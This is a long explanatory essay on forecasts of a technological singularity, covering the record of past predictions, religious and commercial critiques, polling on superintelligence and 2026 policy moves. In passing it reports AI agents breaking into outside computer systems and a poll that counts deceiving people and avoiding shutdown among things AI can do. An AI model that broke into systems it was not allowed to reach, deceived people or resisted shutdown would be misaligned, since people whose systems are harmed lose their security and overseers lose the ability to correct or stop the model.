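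This was the latest of several large changes to the group's forecasts within a year. In December 2025, a new version of its model, described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), had put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the previous version did. A few months later, in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland moved his median for that milestone from early 2032 to mid-2030, and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo moved his from late 2029 to mid-2028. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, but changes this large in both directions suggest that nobody should rely much on any single date.

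One investigation of one company is also limited evidence. Zvi thinks many people overreacted to METR's report, partly because they had ignored earlier signs, and he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below half. Others went further than Lifland. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a slow takeoff, warned in November that AI systems could take control within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause.

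### How earlier forecasts have done

People have been predicting when greater-than-human intelligence will arrive since 1965, and some of the predicted dates have passed. Good thought it more likely than not that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which leaves four years. He also estimated that people would have the means to create it within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023.

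Since at least 2005, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 and the Singularity in 2045. The 2029 prediction will be easier to judge because he has a bet on it with written rules. In 2002, he bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that a machine would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. Many people long considered that date wildly optimistic, but Lifland's new median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher is two years before that. Winning the bet wouldn't settle Kurzweil's 2045 forecast, which also depends on people merging with their machines.

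Musk has predicted much earlier dates. He told the *New York Times* in July 2020 that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years, and in 2024 he said it would probably be smarter than any person by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the second forecast as missed. By August 2026, it had settled five of the twelve well-known predictions it tracks. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses include Altman's forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

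Todd scored eighteen months of AI predictions and found that most people had expected AI to improve too slowly, which is nearly the opposite of the hype that list might suggest. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off. AI experts did better. Only company leaders tended to be too optimistic, and Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to eighteen.

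In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss, which is fair. Eighteen months later, AI was writing over 90 percent of the code at his company, though not necessarily anywhere else.

The two records disagree partly because they cover different forecasts. AI Forecast Ledger picks the "loudest" public predictions, and predictions that little will happen rarely get attention. Todd looked mainly at groups of forecasters who had answered precise questions about test scores and revenue. He also included his own forecasts, which had been too cautious as well. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 94 percent by September.

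AI has progressed faster in mathematics than most researchers expected. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. Ajeya Cotra's influential 2020 report forecast when AGI would arrive by comparing the computing power needed for advanced AI with that of the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* says she was right about the importance of computing power but centred her forecast on the 2050s, which also now looks too late, by about twenty years.

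*AI 2027* forecast some developments too early and others too late. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, and they later raised that to about 75 percent. But they had expected the largest AI company to earn at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. They also now think that, if METR is right, AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the scenario.

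| Forecast | What had happened by December 2026 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, by 2000 | Nobody built one in time. | Too early |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | The period has four years left. | Not yet known |
| Kurzweil, 2005: human-level AI by 2029, the Singularity in 2045 | Neither date has arrived. | Not yet known |
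| Cotra, 2020: AGI around the 2050s | Most forecasters now expect it sooner. | Probably too late |
| Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any person by the end of 2025 | It was not. | Too early |
| AI researchers, 2024: a Millennium-level problem solved around 2054 | OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026. | Too late by 28 years |
| *AI 2027*, 2025: a dated path to superintelligence | Measured progress ran at about 75 percent of the predicted pace. | Somewhat too early |
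| Superforecasters: $90 billion in yearly revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | The two companies passed it by July. | Too low |

People who predicted a single dramatic event have mostly expected it too early, while panels that forecast test scores have mostly underestimated progress. The same forecaster can make both mistakes, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't make someone reliable at predicting when a singularity will arrive. Todd underestimated progress in mathematics but correctly predicted that the economy would carry on much as before.

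## Is the singularity a religious idea or a sales pitch?

People have kept predicting a singularity even though many of the early dates have passed. Some critics explain this by saying that the singularity is an old religious hope in technical language, and others by saying that talking about it brings in money. Both explanations are about why people believe in a singularity, or say they do, rather than whether one will happen. But most people can't check the claims for themselves, so it matters how far they can trust those who make them.

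### The religious parallels

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed case for the first explanation in an article, *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), and a 2010 book with the same main title. He argues that believers in early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought feel alienated from their world, long for a heavenly new one, and expect to receive purified bodies in which to live there. Geraci sees the same pattern in popular books about AI, chiefly those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. In these books, people suffer because their bodies learn slowly, forget quickly and die, but they will soon escape into a virtual world of superhuman machines by "uploading", or copying their minds into computers.

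In *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2010) adds that both groups consider the outcome certain. The ancient writers thought God had planned it, while Kurzweil and Moravec think it follows from evolution. Both groups also expect the dead to return. Kurzweil and Moravec believe that powerful enough computers could simulate dead people so exactly that the copies would be as good as the originals.

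Kurzweil has a personal stake in the singularity. According to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a chapter of Adam Becker's *More Everything Forever*, his father, a conductor, died of a heart attack in 1970, when Kurzweil was 22. Kurzweil keeps fifty boxes of his father's belongings. He hopes an AI will one day combine them with DNA from his father's grave and memories from Kurzweil's own brain to recreate him. He has already fed his father's writings into a language model and asked it about the meaning of life.

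"The rapture of the nerds" has become a popular nickname for the comparison between the singularity and religion. It refers to the Rapture, when many American evangelicals believe Christ will take true believers up from the Earth and leave everyone else behind. The joke comes from Ken MacLeod's novel *The Cassini Division*, which Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (53)*, dates to 1998. A review by Shalizi quotes the novel's wording as "the Rapture for nerds". Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross later used the more familiar wording as a book title, and Doctorow admits on his web page *Argosy Magazine (with Charlie Stross)* that they "nicked" it from MacLeod.

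In MacLeod's novel, though, superhuman machines are real, and the main characters guard humanity against them. The joke is about people who long to join such machines, so someone can make the joke and still believe the machines are possible.

The Rapture also saves only a chosen few. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, Hughes (2012) writes that most believers in the Singularity likewise expect to be among the lucky few who merge with superintelligence. Hughes ran an institute that promotes transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome the limits of their bodies and minds, so he is not a hostile outsider. He quotes a passage in which Moravec imagines robots and uploaded people spreading into space, while humans who "dally too long on slow Earth" risk being eaten for their materials.

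In *The Singularity and the Rapture*, the theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, whose 1970 bestseller *The Late Great Planet Earth* taught many Americans about the Rapture. He notes that both men expect the universe itself to change, beginning within a generation and in distinct stages that people can know in advance. Lindsey thought the biblical prophecies could be fulfilled within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948. Cole-Turner observes that when such dates pass, believers tend to lose confidence in the specific prediction but keep the broader faith.

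These parallels fit some versions of the singularity much better than others.

| Parallel | Kurzweil and Moravec | Vinge | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transformation that will come soon | Yes. Kurzweil gives a date, 2045. | Probably, though he also considered that it might never come | He expected one, but his argument needs no date. |
| Immortality | Yes, and the return of the dead | A possible result, not the central claim | No |
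| A saved elect | Clearly in Moravec. Kurzweil expects most people to benefit. | No. He feared a "sinister elite". | No |
| A guaranteed happy ending | Kurzweil is close to certain of one. | No | Only if the machine is docile |

Good wrote that human survival required building the machine early. That sounds like a promise of salvation, but his argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on it.

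### What a resemblance can show

Critics can argue that religious tradition explains why Kurzweil's claims seem to belong together. This is a better argument than saying that the singularity must be false because it resembles a religion. Even if a machine could design its successor, it wouldn't follow that the dead will return or that everyone will live for ever. But people who grew up with stories about the end of the world may find it natural to combine these ideas, and fail to notice how little evidence there is for some of them.

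Geraci supports this with a comparison to Japan, where people are at least as interested in robots. In Shinto, the country's indigenous religion, objects as well as people have spiritual power, and when industrial robots were new, priests often held rituals as factories introduced them. Japanese writers have pictured robots as partners in ordinary life, whereas Kurzweil and Moravec want people to leave their bodies. If the evidence alone had produced the Western vision, that vision might have been just as popular in Japan. But one country is limited evidence, and Geraci admits that scholars know almost nothing about how most other religions affect robotics.

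Geraci's evidence that these ideas influence engineers is mixed. In a survey he publicised through robotics websites, 30 percent of robot enthusiasts had read at least one of the books he calls apocalyptic, though they didn't necessarily believe what they read. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people at the robotics institute told him that they had never discussed these claims before.

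Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, was more worried about how believers behave. In *One Half a Manifesto*, Lanier (2000) describes a set of beliefs he calls "cybernetic totalism", which he thought many of his colleagues shared. Its followers think that people are only patterns of information and that faster chips will bring better software. They also expect computers to become the masters of matter and life, perhaps around 2020. Lanier calls this last belief an eschatology, a doctrine about the end of the world, and compares it to Marxism because in both the future is already decided. He argues that people who regard technology as an independent force give up responsibility for what they build.

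In an extract from one of his later books, available from the bookseller Powell's, Lanier makes the religious comparison explicit. Someone who expects the Singularity soon may stop designing technology to serve people, just as someone who expects the Rapture soon may see little reason to fix the problems of this life. This criticism would hold even if a singularity eventually came, because people would have neglected useful work while they waited.

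Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that he didn't accept the "cybernetic totalist" label. Sandberg was more sympathetic, writing to fellow futurists that there was a lot of "badly thought out fluff" on the subject and that he was responsible for some of it.

Lanier also had a technical objection, which he asked readers to judge separately. He argued that software was not improving along with hardware. Ten years earlier, his laptop had needed about an hour to index its files for searching. His new laptop was far faster but had to run overnight, partly because disk capacity had grown faster than reading speed. He also saw no evidence that people could write software clever enough to design its own successor.

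Unlike the religious comparison, this objection could show that the prediction was wrong, because it identifies a step that might fail. But it is much weaker now that a program trained on data writes most of Anthropic's code. The religious comparison is as good as it was in 2000 only because it never depended on what software could do.

Hughes quotes a list of differences between the Singularity and the Rapture from Wikipedia, and presumes that a believer added it. According to the list, people would cause the Singularity, nobody knows how it will turn out, insiders have no privileges, and the belief rests on evidence. The first difference is real. The second applies to Vinge more than to Kurzweil, and Moravec's account contradicts the third. As for the fourth, the evidence is stronger for some claims about the Singularity than for others.

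The history of science, which Hughes also covers, offers a stronger reply. In *New Atlantis* (1626), Francis Bacon imagined scientists who would conquer disease and lengthen life, which people had mostly sought to do through religion and magic. A critic at the time could have correctly said that Bacon's hopes resembled the Christian promise of a world without sickness, but could not have predicted from that resemblance whether vaccines would work. Medicine has since eradicated smallpox and helped to more than double life expectancy.

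The argument from self-improving machines also doesn't depend on any of the religious elements. It depends on whether ideas in AI research get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, and we can't answer that question by studying religious history. Religious history is more useful against the claims that writers have added to the argument, such as guaranteed abundance or the return of the dead, because it suggests why people believe them without good evidence.

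### Who gains from the promise

The commercial explanation can be true even if nobody is lying. An executive who expects a singularity can promise investors more than one who expects modest improvements, and so may raise more money and hire more people. As a result, believers could end up running the largest companies.

Sociologists of technological expectations, including Harro van Lente and Arie Rip, describe how promises organise money and work. If funders and researchers accept a promised breakthrough, it becomes a target, and people who miss it have to explain why. Rivals join in for fear of being left behind, which makes the promise look more credible. A promise can therefore direct investment and careers for years before anyone knows whether it will come true.

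Sometimes this helps make the promise come true. *Machines of Loving Grace*, for example, calls Moore's law a decision by the executives who ran the computer industry, though it sounds like a law of nature. Keeping it going took careful planning and enormous amounts of money.

Kurzweil spoke to Congress in favour of a bill to fund research in nanotechnology, which is engineering at the scale of molecules. The bill became law in December 2003, and Geraci credits Kurzweil and other advocates with persuading Congress to double its spending on the field. Kurzweil was then predicting that by the 2020s tiny machines would build almost any product from cheap raw materials, and this promise helped win the funding. No such machines exist, and Becker quotes two Nobel prize-winning chemists who thought the design behind them could never work. The research did produce other useful things, and many scientists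 with no interest in the Singularity had also wanted the money.

Barfield (2025) reported that predictions of superhuman AI helped to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of spending on computers and energy. The promise also attracts students. More than 1,200 people applied for the 40 places on Singularity University's first graduate programme.

Tesla shows how much can depend on such a promise. In 2025 its car deliveries fell by 9 percent and its revenue by about 3 percent, to $94.8 billion, yet investors valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, about 16 times that revenue. Electrek's *Musk claims Tesla will ‘make AGI’ after years of wrong AI predictions* attributes this valuation entirely to the idea that Tesla is an AI and robotics company, and describes Musk's talk of AGI and the Singularity as a way to keep that idea alive. Electrek is openly hostile to Musk. It also says that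 Tesla's shares had mostly moved sideways for three years, so although Musk has a clear motive for such talk, it is harder to show that his announcements raise the share price.

The promise can also help companies with regulators. Becker points out that Kurzweil writes about what "will" happen rather than what people might choose to do. If a technology is inevitable, its makers aren't to blame for the consequences and there is little point in trying to stop them. Warnings can be useful too. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies in effect say "this is so dangerous that only I can operate it", which leaves everyone else dependent on them.

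The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres combined the ideological and commercial criticisms in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL is an acronym for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and effective altruism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements inspired the race to build AGI and descend from twentieth-century eugenics. In their view, talk of safety and of benefiting humanity helps the companies building AGI to gain power and avoid accountability for the harm they already do.

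Gebru and Torres's history is open to the same reply as Geraci's, because a prediction with disreputable origins can still be true. Hughes adds that almost all present-day transhumanists firmly oppose state control of who has children, which was central to eugenics. But Gebru and Torres also make a practical argument that doesn't rely on history. They argue that engineers can test a system for safety when they know what it is for, but AGI is supposed to do everything, so nobody can write a complete list of tests. Companies can still test models for particular dangers, such as skill at hacking, but this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the harm may come from uses they didn't test.

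### What a motive can show

People with no AI to sell, such as Good, Vinge and Chalmers, made these claims well before today's AI boom. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. Such people may want attention or book sales, but they don't need to justify spending on data centres.

These independent thinkers argued that superhuman AI is possible, that it may come soon, or that it could be dangerous, so this reply defends those claims best. It gives little support to the claim that a singularity has already begun, which in 2026 came mainly from Altman and Musk and which most outside experts rejected. Commercial interest may also explain why the public now hears so much about an idea from 1965, though not where the idea came from.

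Another reply is that AI companies publish warnings that could hurt them. A company that only wanted sales would be unlikely to tell customers and regulators that its product might escape human control. Kersting answers that such warnings advertise the product's power. He may be right about some of them, but if both optimism and alarm count as marketing, nothing a company says could be evidence against the sales-pitch theory.

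A fairer test is whether a statement could harm the company making it. A general warning about human extinction does the company little harm and may even impress investors. OpenAI took a greater risk when it disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems, because this gave its critics a specific failure to use against it. Anthropic took a similar risk by letting METR examine its internal data. METR then publicly criticised Anthropic's risk report, although Anthropic also removed much of METR's evidence.

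Barfield also reports an explanation other than marketing from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who suggests that people who are very optimistic about current methods are more likely to work for the companies that use them. If so, the executives mean what they say, but their agreement is still weak evidence that they are right, because the companies attracted people who already agreed.

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a sceptical case that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to adopt new methods and make them safe. They do object to policies that would restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because this would concentrate power, but their forecast rests on how technologies spread.

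Later that year Narayanan and Kapoor wrote a joint article with members of the *AI 2027* team. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until a strong form of AGI appeared, and that such an AGI would not be a normal technology if companies soon built and deployed it. They still disagreed, mostly about how likely that was, and neither side could settle the disagreement by questioning the other's motives.

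Simple arithmetic shows how much a motive should matter. When someone makes a claim, the odds that it is true change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (chance they would say it if true / chance they would say it if false)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a singularity has begun, and then the head of an AI company announces that it has. If he is ten times as likely to say this when it is true as when it is false, the reader's estimate should rise to about 53 percent. If he is only twice as likely, it should rise to about 18 percent. If he would say it either way, out of faith or for money, it should stay at 10 percent.

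So a reader who doesn't trust the speaker at all should return to the original estimate of 10 percent, and should lower it further only if it was itself based on earlier announcements by people with the same motive.

A speaker's faith and financial interests matter more when a claim relies on the speaker's word. Anyone can examine Good's argument without trusting Good. But when a company describes what its unreleased models can do, outsiders have little else to go on, so the speaker's faith and financial interests are a good reason for caution.

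## What does hearing about the singularity do to public opinion and policy?

Few surveys ask about the singularity by name. Many more ask about superintelligence, human extinction or AI in general. The answers show only part of what people think about the singularity, because the word has been used to mean eternal life as well as the end of the human era.

### Who has heard of it?

The most direct figures on public awareness date from April 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), 2,203 American adults said how much they had seen, read or heard about "AI singularity". Twelve percent answered "a lot", 29 percent "some", 27 percent "not much" and 32 percent "nothing at all". Men were four times as likely as women to say they had heard a lot. The question defined the singularity as the point at which AGI exceeds human intelligence.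 That definition omits Vinge's claim that we cannot predict what happens after that point and Good's idea of machines designing ever better machines.

When the same people were then asked whether existing AI tools could achieve the singularity, 61 percent said they definitely or probably could. Only 41 percent had heard at least "some" about the singularity, and two-thirds hadn't used an AI application in the past month. The question offered no "don't know" option, and it began by telling people that technology companies had claimed signs of AGI and that Elon Musk and others wanted a pause. The 61 percent figure therefore probably reflects guesses about an unfamiliar term after a strong hint rather than settled belief.

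Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that nearly two-thirds of adults who had heard of AGI or the singularity supported a pause on advanced AI, compared with slightly over half of all adults. Hearing about the idea may have made people more cautious. But those who had heard of it also used AI more, and people who were already worried may have read more about it. A single survey can't separate these explanations.

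Awareness has probably grown since then. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that about half of Americans were highly aware of AI in February 2026, up from 26 percent in 2022, and the headlines about Altman's remark came later. But in a survey by the research company Public First, 44 percent of Americans said they hadn't known that leading laboratories were trying to create superintelligence, and only 23 percent thought it was a good idea to try.

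A more recent poll does name the singularity, but it is weak evidence of what the general public thinks because the respondents were readers of a science news site who chose to take part. In September 2025, Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to reach the singularity, and 46 percent of the 1,787 who replied wanted development to stop at once, according to *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. The article accompanying the poll also described the singularity as a superintelligent entity that can improve itself and "escape human control", which few people would support.

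### The poll behind the superintelligence statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. More than a thousand people signed, including Nobel laureates and the political strategist Steve Bannon. FLI released a poll measuring public support at the same time.

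For *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI" as systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, including designing better AI. They also read that many researchers expect a rapid step from expert-level to superhuman AI, perhaps within weeks, because the systems could speed up their own improvement.

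Respondents to the survey in the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) had just read a short version of Good's argument, but it apparently didn't persuade them. Few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, though 49 percent expected superhuman AI within five years.

Thirty percent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and 34 percent said that developers should go ahead only after confirming that it was safe and controllable. Most reports quoted the combined figure of 64 percent. Fortune (2025) described the whole group as wanting superintelligence to wait until it is provably safe, although nearly half of them had said it should never be developed. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the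 two answers separately and disclosed that FLI gives money to its publisher.

The campaign's own summary was even less faithful to the data. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), said in an FLI press release that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have counted everyone except the 5 percent who wanted development "as quickly as possible". But about another 11 percent were content to leave superhuman AI to normal business, and Bryson Gillette classed 16 percent as ambiguous. Two-thirds favoured a ban or a wait, which is still a striking result.

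Bryson Gillette also reported that people who knew more about AI wanted stronger regulation. It measured knowledge by asking what AI can already do, and the correct answers included deceiving people and acting to avoid being shut down. Someone who already feared AI would be more likely to get those questions right, so the test partly measured fear. People who said they had advanced knowledge leaned the other way, and 46 percent of them supported unrestricted development.

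Becker objected to Kurzweil on the grounds that people who think a technology is inevitable see little point in trying to stop it. The poll gives some reason to doubt this. Sixty-seven percent of respondents expected somebody to develop superhuman AI, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development. Respondents with the highest knowledge scores were the most likely to expect superhuman AI and also called most strongly for regulation, though they may still have doubted that regulation would work.

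### How much the wording matters

People give very different answers about superhuman AI than about AI in general. In the same month as FLI's poll, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults about AI in general and found that people saw both risks and benefits. The two results don't conflict, because someone can like a chatbot and still want to forbid superintelligence. But a campaigner who presents answers about superhuman AI as opinions on AI in general will mislead people, as will a company that presents answers about AI in general as opinions on superhuman AI.

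Smaller changes matter too. All the questions below are about stopping or delaying advanced AI in some way.

| Survey of Americans | What the question offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July–August 2025 | A temporary pause, proposed by "some experts", on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place | 67% in favour, 16% against |
| Bryson Gillette for FLI, September–October 2025 | An "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
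| Data for Progress, September 2026 | A bill to pause advanced AI temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% in favour, 25% against |
| Public First for Politico, September 2026 | A choice between pausing development to reduce risks and continuing it | 48% for a pause, 31% for continuing |

The two polls from September 2026 are the most useful comparison. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68 percent support for the bill among more than 1,300 likely voters. TheBlaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 48 percent of the 2,064 adults in the Politico poll wanted a pause. The Politico poll had more undecided people, 22 percent against about 7, but this explains only part of the gap. Among those who took a side, 61 percent wanted a pause in the Politico poll and 73 percent backed the bill in the other.

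Much of the remaining difference may come from the options each poll offered. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that Politico's respondents chose between two views, one of which was that more powerful models would bring great benefits. Data for Progress asked about a single proposal, and people tend to agree with a proposal when they aren't offered an alternative. The samples also differed, as one was of likely voters and the other of all adults. Politico's question drew similar answers in Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, where between 45 and 51 percent wanted a pause.

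Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* shows that such questions also often mention who supports the idea. YouGov tested the effect in 2023 by dividing respondents into three groups. One group got a plain question about a six-month pause, another also read that a thousand technology leaders wanted one, and the third read about supporters and opponents. The plain question drew the least support. So people seem to respond to hearing that prominent figures are worried, even when they also hear that others disagree.

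Comparing answers to different pollsters' questions is a risky way to identify a trend. More than three in five Americans told Morning Consult in 2023 that they were concerned about AI as an existential threat. In a March 2025 YouGov poll cited by FLI, 37 percent were concerned that AI could end the human race. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. Concern is unlikely to have dropped by a third or more in two years and then doubled in eighteen months, though it may well have risen in 2026, when employees of AI companies were warning in public that their work could kill everyone.

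Other polls from autumn 2026 agree on the general direction. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent said that AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly, and about eight in ten thought it highly important that the government keep AI under human control. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans wanted to slow AI down but not stop it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI. None of these polls shows how much talk of a singularity shaped people's views. Those views might equally have come from job losses, news of AI agents breaking into computer systems, or *The Terminator*, which a truck driver mentioned to the pollsters' reporters.

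### Do stories of extinction distract people from present harms?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested a common complaint, that dramatic stories about AI destroying humanity draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In three online experiments with 10,800 people, the researchers decided at random who received a message so that they could measure its effect on opinion.

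One group of participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another group read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in subject but not in how sensational they were.

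The first study, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the samples were balanced by gender and ideology. The original question about what AI could do turned out to mix how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so Hoes and Gilardi added separate questions about likelihood and impact, and used all three measures in the last study.

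They had also registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if the headlines did nothing, so they report P values corrected for the number of tests. A small P value means a difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change after extinction headlines | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
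| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
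| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. A rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is equivalent to 28 in every 100 people moving up one point while the rest didn't change their answers.

Only one of the seven figures for immediate harm is negative, though they should be negative if extinction stories distracted people from such harms. That one, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction. It deserves some attention, but it didn't reappear in the larger third study. People also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

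These results are good evidence against a strong distraction effect on individuals. They don't show how long the change in opinion lasts, because participants read five headlines and answered one survey. By 2024 most participants, including those in the control group, had probably already heard warnings that AI could cause human extinction, which would make the measured effect smaller than the effect of hearing the idea for the first time. Kurzweil's hopeful version might also affect people quite differently from a headline about catastrophe.

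Institutions could be distracted even if individuals aren't. People can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a foundation that pays for one kind of research has less money for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's finding about individuals but says the finding leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

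The claim about institutions also has weak steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) points out that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear. But it grants that technology executives who resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could distract from current harms, whether or not they mention extinction.

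### The vocabulary reaches government

The clearest example of a government adopting this vocabulary is an executive order that Donald Trump signed on 29 September 2026, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence". It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) groups the order with Trump's earlier renaming of a gulf and a lake.

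DNA India's *Trump renames AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* explains that, under the order, the existing legal definition of AI applies to the new term for now, and that the president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new one to Congress. The existing definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. A program that recommends films meets that definition, though it falls far short of superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

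According to *Trump renames AI 'Super Intelligence', calls it 'much bigger than internet'* (Goel, 2026), the order says that today's systems have outgrown the old name and that the new one better captures their "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". This is documented influence on official language, but it isn't evidence that officials had accepted an argument about runaway machines, and Trump opposed slowing AI development.

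On the same day, technology companies signed a voluntary "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Goel lists its measures: monitoring models for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, assigning internal teams to check the safeguards, hiring outside auditors and setting up independent board committees. Today's AI could already pose all three kinds of risk. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and Trump said of the companies, "They're going to police themselves". Goel doesn't mention job losses or bias among the risks. That fits the worry about institutional distraction, but an accord with a plainer title might have left them out too.

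Earlier that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had used almost the same word for the opposite purpose. Their bill would halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had set rules, and it would ban superintelligent programs outright. Common Dreams describes them as able to surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. The ban therefore targets an outcome rather than recursive self-improvement, and a regulator would have to decide when a program had surpassed human cognition.

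The campaigns that came before the bill may have influenced it. FLI's statement had called for a ban eleven months earlier, and in July more than 1,100 researchers at AI companies had asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. The timing and the similar demands are consistent with such an influence, but the researchers and the politicians were also reacting to the same incidents, including AI agents that broke into outside computer systems. Better evidence would be a sponsor who named the statement as a reason, or a draft that borrowed its text.

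TheBlaze claims more specifically that warnings from current and former Anthropic employees prompted Dario Amodei to write in favour of a slowdown. If so, the warnings influenced a company head, not the law, and he had already been writing about the dangers of powerful AI for years. In Europe, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, backed a more cautious approach to the most powerful models and announced talks with leading laboratories. IRTAFAX reports her speech alongside the Politico poll, but doesn't say that polls or warnings persuaded her.

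*WHO and artificial intelligence* uses a distinction between "strong" narratives about AI, which include the singularity, superintelligence and conscious machines, and "weak" ones about particular applications. Public debate and academic writing mostly repeat the strong kind, while policy documents mix the two. A strong narrative in a policy document shows that the idea reached its writers, but not that it changed the policy they chose.

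If the new American name catches on, opinion polls will also become harder to interpret. A voter who tells a pollster in 2027 that she opposes "super intelligence" might mean a machine that outthinks all of humanity or ordinary software such as an email filter.

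## How should public talk about the singularity be judged?

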